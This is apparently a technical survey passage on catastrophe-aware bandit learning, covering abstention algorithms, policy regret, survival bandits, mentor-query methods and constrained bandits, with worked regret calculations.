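The published proof reaches the same weighted average, but its last line replaces that average with a weaker bound, the smaller of the two amounts times the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This bound is 0 for a learner that never commits and for one that is certain to commit, so it doesn't establish linear growth. The inequality above fills the gap, and the theorem is correct.

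Liaw and Plaut conclude that the best strategy in this situation is to abstain in every round. Worst-case expected regret alone doesn't support that advice. With $L=1$ and a horizon of 10,000, always abstaining has a regret of 10,000 under $r^+$. Now suppose a learner flips a fair coin, commits in the first round on heads, and always abstains on tails. If it commits, it can tell which function is true by whether it loses 9,999 or gains 1, even with moderate noise. Its expected regret is about 5,000 under either function, half the worst-case regret of always abstaining. But under $r^-$ it has a 50% chance of a loss that it could never make up in the remaining rounds.

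The theorem also depends on the learner learning nothing when it abstains. In *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, Yang, Jin and Tan (2024) let a learner choose an action, decline its reward and still see what the reward would have been. Their stylized example is a trial of a hazardous treatment, in which researchers pay for protective medication or insurance in advance and still observe the outcome. With that option, the learner at distance $T$ could decline once and see whether committing was harmful, losing at most 1.

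Yang and colleagues remark that if the learner saw nothing when it abstained, it might as well skip the round, and their model would become trivial. Their actions have fixed means, so skipping a round cannot protect the learner from an unusually dangerous context. Abstaining does offer that protection in Liaw and Plaut's model, so it is useful even though it teaches the learner nothing.

### The algorithm

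Liaw and Plaut's algorithm needs to know $L$, the horizon $T$ and the noise level $\sigma$. Before the first round, it draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and divides the space into cubes, called bins, with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. The bins that touch the ball form the trusted region. Each round then goes as follows:

1. If the context lies outside the trusted region, the learner abstains.
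2. If the context lies in a trusted bin $B$, the learner calculates $\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k_B)+L\sqrt{n}\,w$. Here $k_B$ is the number of times it has committed in that bin, $\hat\mu_B$ is the average reward it observed there, and $\gamma(k_B)$ is a margin for error.
3. If the result is negative, the learner abstains. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

The margin $\gamma(k)$ is infinite before the first commitment in a bin and then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The term $L\sqrt{n}\,w$ allows for differences within the bin, since $\sqrt{n}\,w$ is the greatest distance between two of its points. Abstaining adds no data, so once a bin fails the test, the learner abstains there from then on.

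For one-dimensional contexts, a million rounds, $L=1$ and noise with $\sigma=1$, the trusted region extends 13.8 in each direction and contains about 2,760 bins of width 0.01. The margin is about $10.6/\sqrt{k}$ with the usual constant for sub-Gaussian noise. The table assumes that the mean reward of committing is $1-|x|$, that the observed averages equal the true means, and that enough contexts arrive in the bin.

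| Distance from the origin | Mean reward of committing | Commitments before the learner stops | Total loss in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | −4 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | −1 | about 115 | about 115 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | about 13,800 | about 1,380 |

Of a million contexts drawn from the Cauchy distribution, about 1,400 fall in the bin at distance 1.1. The learner never stops committing there, but it loses only about 140 in total.

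The algorithm therefore does not prevent harmful commitments inside the trusted region. Committing is harmful in about 2,560 of the 2,760 bins, and the learner commits at least once in every harmful bin that receives a context. The algorithm does limit the size of each mean loss, and it stops committing when the evidence of harm is strong enough.

Liaw and Plaut recommend pessimism under uncertainty, meaning a preference for inaction when evidence is insufficient, but the algorithm is pessimistic only outside the trusted region. Inside it, the algorithm treats an untested bin optimistically, as KL-UCB treats an untested action. Their conference poster labels the sum $\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k_B)$ "UCB".

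In the running example, the algorithm's behavior depends on where the dangerous contexts lie. Suppose the ordinary contexts are all at the origin of a one-dimensional space, $L$ is 200, and the noise has $\sigma=1$. Over 10,000 rounds the trusted radius is about 9.2. If the dangerous contexts are at distance 20, the algorithm never commits in them and has no regret. If they are at distance 6, it commits in the first one and abstains in the rest. The worst policies do far worse, but that one commitment is still a disaster, with a loss of 1,000.

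The radius depends on the horizon but not on $L$. With $L=100$ and a million rounds, the learner may test contexts in which committing has a mean loss of nearly 1,400. A designer who could not accept such a loss would have to choose a smaller radius.

The radius also limits regret when the learner's estimates are wrong. Liaw and Plaut prove that all the observed averages stay within their margins with probability at least $1-1/T$. If any average falls outside its margin, the regret per round is still at most about $1+L\ln T$, because the learner never commits outside the trusted region. With $L=1$ and a million rounds, such failures add at most about 15 to total expected regret.

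### What the regret bound says

Theorem 5.2 states that the algorithm's expected regret is at most of the order of the sum of two terms,

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\,\bar\nu(\ln T).$$

$\bar\nu(R)$ is the probability that a context lies at distance $R$ or more. The contexts must come independently from one fixed distribution. If that distribution is Cauchy, a careless first commitment can lead to infinite expected regret, while this algorithm has sublinear regret on the same problem.

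The term $T\bar\nu(\ln T)$ accounts for the gains missed by abstaining outside the trusted region, at most 1 for each context. For any fixed distribution, the share of contexts outside the region goes to zero as $T$ grows. If that share falls like $e^{-R/2}$, where $R = \ln T$ is the region's radius, the term is $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 for a million rounds. With Cauchy contexts, about 4.6 per cent lie outside at a million rounds, which can mean 46,000 missed gains, and halving that share takes a trillion rounds because the radius grows so slowly. In Theorem 4.2, every context lies outside the region, so the term equals $T$.

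Liaw and Plaut suggest that a designer who knows the distribution could let the radius grow like a small power of $T$. For a million rounds, a radius of $T^{0.3}$ is about 63 and would exclude only 1 per cent of Cauchy contexts. But with $L=1$, the learner's mean loss in a single round could then be nearly 63.

The other term is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and its exponent comes from the choice of bin width. If the mean reward in a bin is $-\mu$, the learner needs roughly $\ln T/\mu^2$ commitments to establish that the bin is harmful, and it loses about $\mu$ each time. The total is $\ln T/\mu$, so slightly harmful bins cost the most. For bins with $\mu$ above about $w$, the cost per bin is at most $\ln T/w$. There are about $(\ln T/w)^n$ bins, so together they cost up to

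$$\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{w^{n+1}}.$$

In bins with mean rewards closer to zero, the learner may never stop, but it loses only about $w$ per round, or $wT$ in all. Smaller bins reduce this second loss but increase the first. Ignoring logarithms, the two losses are equal when $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$, where each is $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$.

The table sets all constants to 1. Its last column gives the horizon beyond which the whole term is smaller than $T$.

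| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Power of $T$ alone, $T$ = 1 million | With the factor $(\ln T)^{n+1}$ | Term falls below $T$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 | about 1.9 million | about 24 million rounds |
| 2 | 3/4 | about 31,600 | about 83 million | about $10^{20}$ rounds |
| 10 | 11/12 | about 316,000 | about $10^{18}$ | about $10^{390}$ rounds |

For one dimension and a million rounds, $(\ln T)^2$ is about 191, which raises the bound to 1.9 million. Always abstaining requires no learning and has a regret of at most one million, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the algorithm at this horizon. With the constants included and $L=\sigma=1$, the explicit bound in the proof is about 990 million.

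Part of the logarithmic factor comes from the proof, which bounds the regret in every harmful bin by the regret in a slightly harmful one. The bins share $T$ rounds, so they can't all have that much regret. Combining this fact with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality halves the exponent of the logarithm in the leading term. For one dimension and a million rounds, that term becomes about 138,000 with constants of 1, and the other regret inside the region adds about 29,000. The algorithm's regret may therefore be much lower than its published guarantee.

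The exponent itself is normal for Lipschitz problems. For contexts between 0 and 1, Slivkins gives a bound of order $T^{2/3}(LK\ln T)^{1/3}$, where $K$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $L=1$, this is about 30,000 for a million rounds. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) considers a learner that chooses an action from a $d$-dimensional unit cube, with mean rewards between 0 and 1. Its bound again has the exponent $(d+1)/(d+2)$, with a logarithmic factor of only $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

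The bins also offer less protection when there are many dimensions. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the trusted region contains more than $10^{16}$ bins. Unless the contexts are tightly clustered, nearly every context arrives in a bin that the learner has never tried, so the test hardly ever stops the learner from committing. The radius still limits each loss.

### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut ran small simulations to illustrate the algorithm, and say that rigorous testing is beyond the paper's scope. The contexts were single numbers, drawn either from a normal distribution with variance 5 or from a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. The mean reward for committing was either 1 in every context or $1-|x|$ in context $x$, with normal noise of variance 1. They ran each algorithm ten times, with horizons of up to 500,000 rounds.

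They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard method called Lipschitz UCB1. Lipschitz UCB1 also divides the contexts into bins, but it runs an ordinary bandit algorithm in every bin, however far from the origin.

| Mean reward of committing | Contexts | Lipschitz UCB1 | Liaw and Plaut's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | Normal | Low regret | Low regret |
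| 1 everywhere | Cauchy | Low regret | Low regret |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | Normal | Low regret | Low regret |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | Cauchy | Very high regret | Low regret |

When committing always gave a reward of 1, always abstaining was the worst strategy. When the reward fell with distance, always committing did very badly with both normal and Cauchy contexts. Always abstaining had linear regret in that case, with an expected regret of about 0.18 per round for normal contexts and 0.28 for Cauchy contexts, or about 88,000 and 140,000 over 500,000 rounds.

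The normal contexts hardly tested the trusted radius. At the longest horizon the radius is 13.1, nearly six standard deviations from the origin, so a run would almost never include a context outside it. With Cauchy contexts, about 24,000 of the 500,000 lie outside. When committing gives 1 everywhere, the learner misses all the gains from these contexts, but they make up only about 5 per cent of the total.

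In about half of all Cauchy runs of that length, at least one context is more than 459,000 from the origin. A learner that commits there loses more in one round than it could gain in all the others. Lipschitz UCB1 does commit in distant bins because, like any ordinary bandit algorithm, it begins by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm has a mean loss of at most about 12 in any round.

Liaw and Plaut also tracked their algorithm over time in the runs where the reward fell with distance. The number of bins it had found harmful rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The simulations favour the algorithm in some respects, since the contexts have one dimension and the reward falls at exactly the rate the algorithm was set to assume. Liaw and Plaut had also planned to include a rival algorithm designed for risk, but they could not find one that allowed a fair comparison.

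### Where the assumptions may fail

The limit on each loss depends entirely on the Lipschitz condition. If committing suddenly became disastrous at distance 5, the learner would still treat that context as safe enough to test. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real rewards may change abruptly and that contexts may drift or depend on earlier ones.

The learner also has to know $L$ and the noise level in advance. It doesn't need to know the horizon, because it can restart with a doubled estimate whenever the current one runs out, but learning $L$ safely is harder. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) estimates $L$ in an initial phase of pure exploration by sampling every cell of a grid many times. With ten cells and 10,000 samples in each, its error bound is about 0.39 at 99 per cent confidence. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so those 100,000 samples can't do great harm.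 When losses are unlimited, the learner must avoid sampling everywhere. Sampling only near the origin would be safer, but the reward might fall more steeply farther out.

Liaw and Plaut also point out that the algorithm learns about each bin only from that bin's own data, although the Lipschitz condition makes data from nearby bins informative too. If $L$ were 1 and the learner had established that committing at a particular point gives at least 0.5, it could safely commit anywhere within 0.5 of that point. They suggest that the trusted region could expand in this way around bins where committing has proved beneficial. Such a learner could wait for evidence of safety before committing in a new place, whereas the present algorithm keeps committing until it has evidence of harm.

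Liaw and Plaut's last reservation is that any fixed loss in their model becomes small compared with a long enough horizon, and so stops counting as irreparable. The trusted radius grows with $T$ for this reason, so a learner with a longer horizon accepts larger individual losses. They note that an error can be irreparable at every horizon only in a different kind of model, such as one where a bad action leads to a state the learner can never leave.

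## What if a catastrophe ends the process or changes what follows?

In the running example, a learner that commits in a dangerous context loses 1,000 and then meets the same contexts it would have met anyway. But many disasters change what comes next. A wrecked car makes no more trips, and a bankrupt firm makes no more decisions. Cumulative regret can then be zero for a learner that has done terribly, because regret compares the learner's actions only with other actions in the contexts the learner met.

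Two rounds are enough to produce this result. In the first round, committing gives a reward of 1 and abstaining gives 0. If the learner abstains, the second context is ordinary, and committing there gives 1. If the learner commits, the second context is a wreck in which every action gives −1,000.

| Choices | Total reward | Regret in round 1 | Regret in round 2 | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
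| Commit, then anything | 1 − 1,000 = −999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain, then commit | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Committing has no regret in the first round because it gives the higher immediate reward, and none in the second round because all actions in the wreck are equally bad. It therefore has lower regret than the second plan, even though it earns 1,000 less.

Similarly, if a disaster ends the run, regret leaves out the gains the learner would have made afterward. Suppose the first dangerous context in the running example arrives in round 5, and committing there loses 1,000 and stops play. The learner's regret is 1,000, the same as if it had made only this mistake and kept playing. It also misses 8,996 later gains, but regret is summed only over the rounds that were played.

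### Comparing whole histories

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) examines this problem in bandits where an "adversary" sets the losses and can react to everything the learner has done so far. The adversary need not be hostile. Standard regret then compares the learner with an impossible alternative, which takes different actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner's original ones.

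As Arora and colleagues point out, a learner can achieve low regret in this setting either by choosing well or by making the alternatives worse. For example, it could find an action that causes every action to have the maximum loss in the next round, and repeat it forever. Its regret would stay below a constant, which is the best possible rate, while its losses would be as high as possible.

Their remedy, called policy regret, compares complete histories:

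$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{(y_1,\dots,y_T)}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$ after a given history of actions, the $X$s are the learner's actions, and the $y$s are the actions in an alternative sequence. The minimum ranges over a set of sequences fixed in advance, often those that repeat a single action. If the set includes every sequence, the policy regret in the two-round example is 1,000 for committing first and 0 for abstaining and then committing.

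Policy regret measures the damage correctly, but no learner can guarantee that it stays low. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that picks the action the learner is most likely to take first. If the learner takes that action in the first round, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0. With two actions, the learner takes the chosen one first with probability at least one half, so its expected loss is at least about $T/2$, while always taking the other action loses nothing. The learner's standard regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

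The outlook is better if the adversary's memory is limited, so that losses depend only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. The learner can then hold each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and report the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm, as if the batch were one round. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the losses are the same as if the learner had taken that action all along. If the ordinary algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret against the best fixed action is at most

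$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

For a million rounds, a memory of one round, batches of 100 rounds and $R(J)=\sqrt{J}$, this is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. Batching works because the effect of any mistake wears off after $m$ rounds. It doesn't help with catastrophes, because their effects are permanent.

Standard regret and policy regret can favour opposite behaviour, even when an action affects only the current reward and the next one. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no standard regret. A small example shows that it need not. Suppose committing adds 1 to the current reward but takes 3 from the next one. Over 10,000 rounds, always committing gives a total of −19,997 but has no standard regret, because committing is always the better action given what has already happened. Always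 abstaining gives a total of 0 and has a standard regret of 10,000. Policy regret against the best fixed action is 0 for always abstaining and 19,997 for always committing.

### When losses can use up the budget

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study a plain bandit in which play can end early. The learner starts with a budget $B$ and adds each reward, which may be negative. If the budget falls to zero, the learner is ruined and play stops. The budget might be an investor's capital, or the total harm an ethics committee will tolerate before it stops a drug trial.

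A ruined learner finishes with a total of about $-B$, which is small compared with what a survivor can earn over a long horizon. Riou and colleagues therefore suggest, as an informal guide, that

$$\text{expected reward}\;\approx\;\text{probability of survival}\times\text{expected reward without the budget}.$$

An ordinary bandit algorithm tries to maximize only the last factor. One of their simulations has a budget of 9 and three actions, each with rewards of −1, 0 or 1. If a learner always takes the same action, its probability of eventual ruin is the ratio of the probability of −1 to the probability of 1, with that ratio raised to the power $B$. If the ratio is 1 or more, ruin is certain.

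| Action | Probability of −1 | Probability of 1 | Mean reward | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.8^9$, about 13% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $0.5^9$, about 0.2% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 100% |

By the approximate formula, always taking action A earns about 1,730 over 20,000 rounds, and always taking B earns about 1,000. Someone who knew the probabilities could earn about 1,955 by starting with B and switching to A when the budget reached 50, where A's risk of ruin is only about 1 in 70,000. The best action therefore depends on the remaining budget, but the per-round benchmark uses A from the beginning.

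A learner that doesn't know the probabilities has a harder task than in an ordinary bandit. Riou and colleagues show in Proposition 6 that for any policy, there is some problem on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to $T$.

A budget of 1 shows why. Suppose there are two actions. One gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, the other has these probabilities reversed, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In at least one of the two cases, its first choice is wrong with probability at least one half, and a wrong choice causes immediate ruin with probability 0.9. The learner's chance of survival in that case is at most about 49 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if it always took the good action. Over 10,000 rounds the difference in expected reward is about 3,200, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

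### How to share out the risk of ruin

Since no policy can be nearly best on every problem, Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy that earns more on some problem must earn less on another. Only differences proportional to $T$ count.

They begin with a framework called EXPLOIT, which divides the budget among the actions. The learner may take an action only while that action still has some of its own share left. Ruin therefore requires every action to lose its whole share. In the simulated problem with equal shares of 3, the probability of ruin is

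$$0.8^3\times 0.5^3\times 1\approx 0.064.$$

The order in which the learner takes the actions does not affect this figure, so the learner can apply a standard algorithm such as UCB to the actions that have budget left, without adding to the risk of ruin.

But the learner may permanently lose a good action. If it keeps trying action A, A has a 51 per cent chance of eventually using up its share of 3. The learner would then have to rely on B, which earns half as much on average.

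The full algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, corrects this when the budget exceeds $nB^2$, where $n$ is set in advance. It restarts with that amount as its new starting budget and gives every action a larger share, including actions it had dropped. It restarts again at $2nB^2$, $3nB^2$ and so on. With $n=10$ and $B=9$, the first restart comes at 810, and each action gets a share of 270. The chance that action A ever loses all of that share is less than 1 in $10^{26}$.

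Riou and colleagues prove that this algorithm is Pareto-optimal if $n=\log T$ and all rewards are −1, 0 or 1. As the horizon grows, its probability of ruin approaches that of the original shares, and its average reward in surviving runs approaches the highest mean reward. They conjecture that the result also holds for other rewards between −1 and 1.

Pareto optimality is a weak standard, however, because every division of the budget into positive whole shares is Pareto-optimal for the probability of ruin. In the example, that probability is about 0.6 per cent if A, B and C get shares of 1, 7 and 1, but 40 per cent if they get 1, 1 and 7. Neither division is better on every problem, so the designer has to decide which problems matter most.

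In the 200 simulated runs of this problem, Thompson sampling was ruined in 30 per cent and UCB in 10 per cent. EXPLOIT-UCB and three versions of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE were ruined in 4.5 to 8 per cent, which fits the predicted 6.4 per cent. These four methods differed by at most seven runs, which could easily be due to chance.

In this model, ruin matters mainly because it prevents later rewards, so a learner with only a few rounds left has little reason to avoid it. In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) add a penalty $\lambda$ for ruin itself. Their learner estimates an action's consequences by repeatedly simulating the remaining rounds with rewards drawn from those it has already observed. They ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions, a horizon of 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5.

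| Method | Share of runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Simulation, $\lambda=0$ | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Simulation, $\lambda=10$ | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Simulation, $\lambda=100$ | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Simulation, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Raising the penalty to as much as 100 made the learner more cautious and improved both survival and reward. Raising it further improved survival slightly but reduced reward. Veroutis and Godin give no regret bound and leave defining regret for a learner with two goals to future work.

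A budget also gives the learner some warning. When each round can use up at most 1 unit of the budget, ruin takes at least $B$ bad rounds, and the learner can become more careful as the budget shrinks. The learner gets no such warning when a single action can end the process.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues model that situation by letting the payoff itself be a probability. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is then the product

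$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T.$$

Regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can ask the mentor what to do in the current context and learns only from the answers.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe, and the learner's risk of catastrophe in round $t$ is $0.001/\sqrt{t}$. The risk starts at one in a thousand and falls to one in a million by round 1,000,000. Over those million rounds, the risks add up to about 2, an average of two in a million per round, and the chance of surviving all of them is about $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 per cent. Over 100 million rounds, the average falls to 0.2 in a million, but the total rises to 20 and the chance of survival drops to about 1 in 500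 million.

The total risk must therefore go to zero, and not just the average. If the mentor is nearly safe, it is enough for the ordinary sum of the differences to do so. Write $\mu_t^m$ for the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same context. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$1-\prod_{t}\mu_t\;\le\;\sum_{t}(1-\mu_t)=\underbrace{\sum_t(1-\mu_t^m)}_{\text{mentor's total risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_t(\mu_t^m-\mu_t)}_{\text{additive regret}}.$$

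If the mentor's risks add up to 0.02 and the additive regret is 0.01, the learner's chance of catastrophe is at most 3 per cent. If the mentor's risks add up to 5, the inequality does not limit that chance, and a learner could match the mentor and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all.

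### Why a few questions are not enough

A safe mentor helps only if the learner asks about the right contexts. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks a number of questions sublinear in $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, as $T$ grows. In the worst case, then, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid. The result holds even if the contexts are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

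The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a separate coin flip decides which, so an answer in one section provides no information about the others. The riskier action carries no extra risk at the edges of its section and the most in the middle.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the learner asks 1,000 questions, and the risk changes with the context at a rate of 1. The unsafe action then has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds. About half of its guesses are wrong, so the risks add up to $450{,}000/40{,}000=11.25$, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

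The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 500 sections, the learner could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the total risk would be only about 0.125.

### Asking in unfamiliar contexts

Two assumptions together rule out this construction. The first, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from an earlier, similar context is nearly as safe as asking again. Copying raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two contexts. The construction satisfies this assumption, so the second is also needed.

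The other assumption limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of contexts to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For policies of the form "commit if the context is below some threshold", it is 1, because no such policy commits at 0.6 and abstains at 0.3. A learner that sees the mentor commit at 0.6 can therefore infer that the mentor commits at every lower number. In the impossibility proof, the mentor's policy can switch in every section, so the VC dimension grows without limit.

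If the policy class has a finite VC dimension, the contexts must also be smooth, meaning that their distribution cannot concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary may choose each context exactly, Plaut and colleagues instead require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This condition is stricter, and even the threshold policies do not meet it.

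Under either pair of conditions, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and draws one according to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
2. The learner looks for an earlier answer in which the mentor took the proposed action in a nearby context. If there is none, it asks the mentor and takes the action that the mentor shows it.
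3. If there is such an answer, the learner takes the proposed action.

In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, the learner asks the mentor for help even if the context is familiar. It then lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the risk of each one. For one-dimensional contexts and a million rounds, the learner treats a context as familiar only within 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. With $L=1$, each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01. The learner doesn't need to know $L$, because it chooses a shorter distance when the horizon is longer.

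*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* later generalized this result by showing how to convert any algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions well into one that avoids catastrophe. With the paper's choice of settings, the regret bound is somewhat higher, but the algorithm needs to query the mentor less often. The table gives both sets of rates for one-dimensional contexts, again without constants and logarithms.

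| | Additive regret | Number of questions | Regret, $T$ = 1 million | Questions, $T$ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | about 32,000 |

The omitted factors matter at this scale. For a million rounds, a factor of $\ln T$ is about 14. It raises the first bound on questions to 1.4 million, more than the number of rounds, and the second bound on regret to 0.44, which would be a poor guarantee against catastrophe.

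### Traps

The product objective includes the learner's risk of catastrophe in each round, but its comparison with the mentor still uses the contexts that the learner encountered. Suppose an early action leads to a region where every action has a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The mentor would do no better there, so the learner has no regret for those rounds, even if the mentor would never have entered the region.

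Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could earn high reward in a world where its actions determine the later contexts, some mistakes are irreversible, and it gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives a positive answer. It uses a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next context depend on the current context and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per round. The learner and the mentor start from the same distribution of contexts, and each then follows its own path. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the reward is 1 per round in Heaven and 0 in Hell, so a learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. If regret were measured on the learner's own contexts, it would be zero after the learner entered Hell.

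The paper splits the new regret in two by adding and subtracting the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's contexts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_t r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m))-\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))}_{\text{state-based}}+\underbrace{\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the learner's context, $s_t^m$ is the mentor's, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The regret is the expected value of the whole expression. In the two-round example, a mentor that abstains and then commits earns 1, while a learner that commits first earns −999. In the learner's contexts, the mentor's actions would earn $0-1{,}000=-1{,}000$. The state-based part is therefore 1,001 and the action-based part is −1. Standard regret against this mentor would be negative, even though the learner earns 1,000 less than the mentor.

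The paper uses the total risk to bound the state-based part. Here a catastrophe means leaving the mentor's course, and one departure can forfeit at most the reward of all remaining rounds. If the additive regret in the catastrophe model is at most $\delta$ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, the regret in the new model is at most $(T+1)\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a million rounds, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. If $\delta$ stayed at 0.01 for longer horizons, the bound would grow linearly, so the proof needs a total risk that vanishes as $T$ grows. For one-dimensional contexts, the resulting regret is of order $T^{3/4}\log T$, and the learner still makes only about $T^{3/4}$ queries.

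Sublinear regret in this model makes an early fall into a trap unlikely, since that would add regret proportional to $T$. It barely limits the probability of a trap in the last ten rounds, which adds at most 10. The separate bound on total risk covers these late traps because it counts a risk equally whenever it occurs.

The guarantee compares the learner with its mentor, so a learner that matches a safe but mediocre mentor satisfies it. According to the paper, Kosoy's 2019 work allowed a learner to approach the best possible reward if its mentor took only safe actions and sometimes took the best one. That result required finitely many contexts and hypotheses about the world, whereas the new one allows infinitely many contexts.

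The guarantee also depends on the learner recognizing unfamiliar contexts. The learner must measure the distance between contexts correctly, and contexts that are close together must carry similar risks. The paper gives the example of X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a learner that compared spots only by size would treat a dangerous context as familiar. The authors argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart, but they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem.

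The mentor has to answer many more questions when contexts have more dimensions. With ten-dimensional contexts, the number of questions is of order $T^{21/22}$, or about 534,000 in a million rounds with a constant of 1. One reason is that the learner gets information only from the mentor. It learns nothing from a near miss, unlike a person who takes more care with food after surviving serious food poisoning.

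## What does regret mean when the benchmark must also be safe?

A designer without a mentor can measure harm directly. After each action, the learner observes two numbers, one for reward and one for harm, and tries to earn reward while keeping harm below a limit. In a drug trial, the reward might be symptom relief and the harm might be the severity of side effects. The designer then has to decide how much harm is tolerable, instead of how many missed gains are as bad as one disaster.

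Once there is a limit, the action with the highest mean reward may be one that the learner should not take, so the per-round benchmark is the wrong target. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, study bandits without contexts and call a set of probabilities for the actions safe if its expected cost is within the limit. They measure regret against the safe choice of probabilities that has the highest expected reward. With contexts, the safe benchmark is the best policy that meets the limit:

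$$\text{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(\pi^*)-r(p_t)\big],\qquad \pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\{\,r(\pi):c(\pi)\le b\,\}.$$

Here $r(\pi)$ and $c(\pi)$ are the mean reward and mean cost of policy $\pi$, $b$ is the limit, and $p_t$ is the policy the learner follows in round $t$.

### Regret below zero

Suppose there are three actions. The unsafe action has a mean reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the good safe action a mean reward of 0.6 and no cost, and the poor safe action a mean reward of 0.2 and no cost. If the cost limit is 0, the safe benchmark always takes the good safe action and earns 6,000 over 10,000 rounds.

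| Learner | Total reward | Regret | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always good safe | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always poor safe | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 10,000 | −4,000 | 10,000 |
| Alternates unsafe and poor safe | 6,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The learner that alternates has the same regret as one that always takes the best safe action, yet it breaks the limit in half the rounds. Each unsafe round earns 0.4 more than the benchmark, which offsets the loss from one poor round. Always taking the unsafe action gives the lowest regret.

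Regret against the best action in each round is never negative, but regret against the best safe action can be. Sarkar and Sinha (2026) explain why in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*. The benchmark must meet the cost limit in every round, while the learner may exceed it somewhat. Low regret is therefore no evidence of good behaviour unless it is reported with the constraint violation, the amount by which the learner's cost exceeded the limit.

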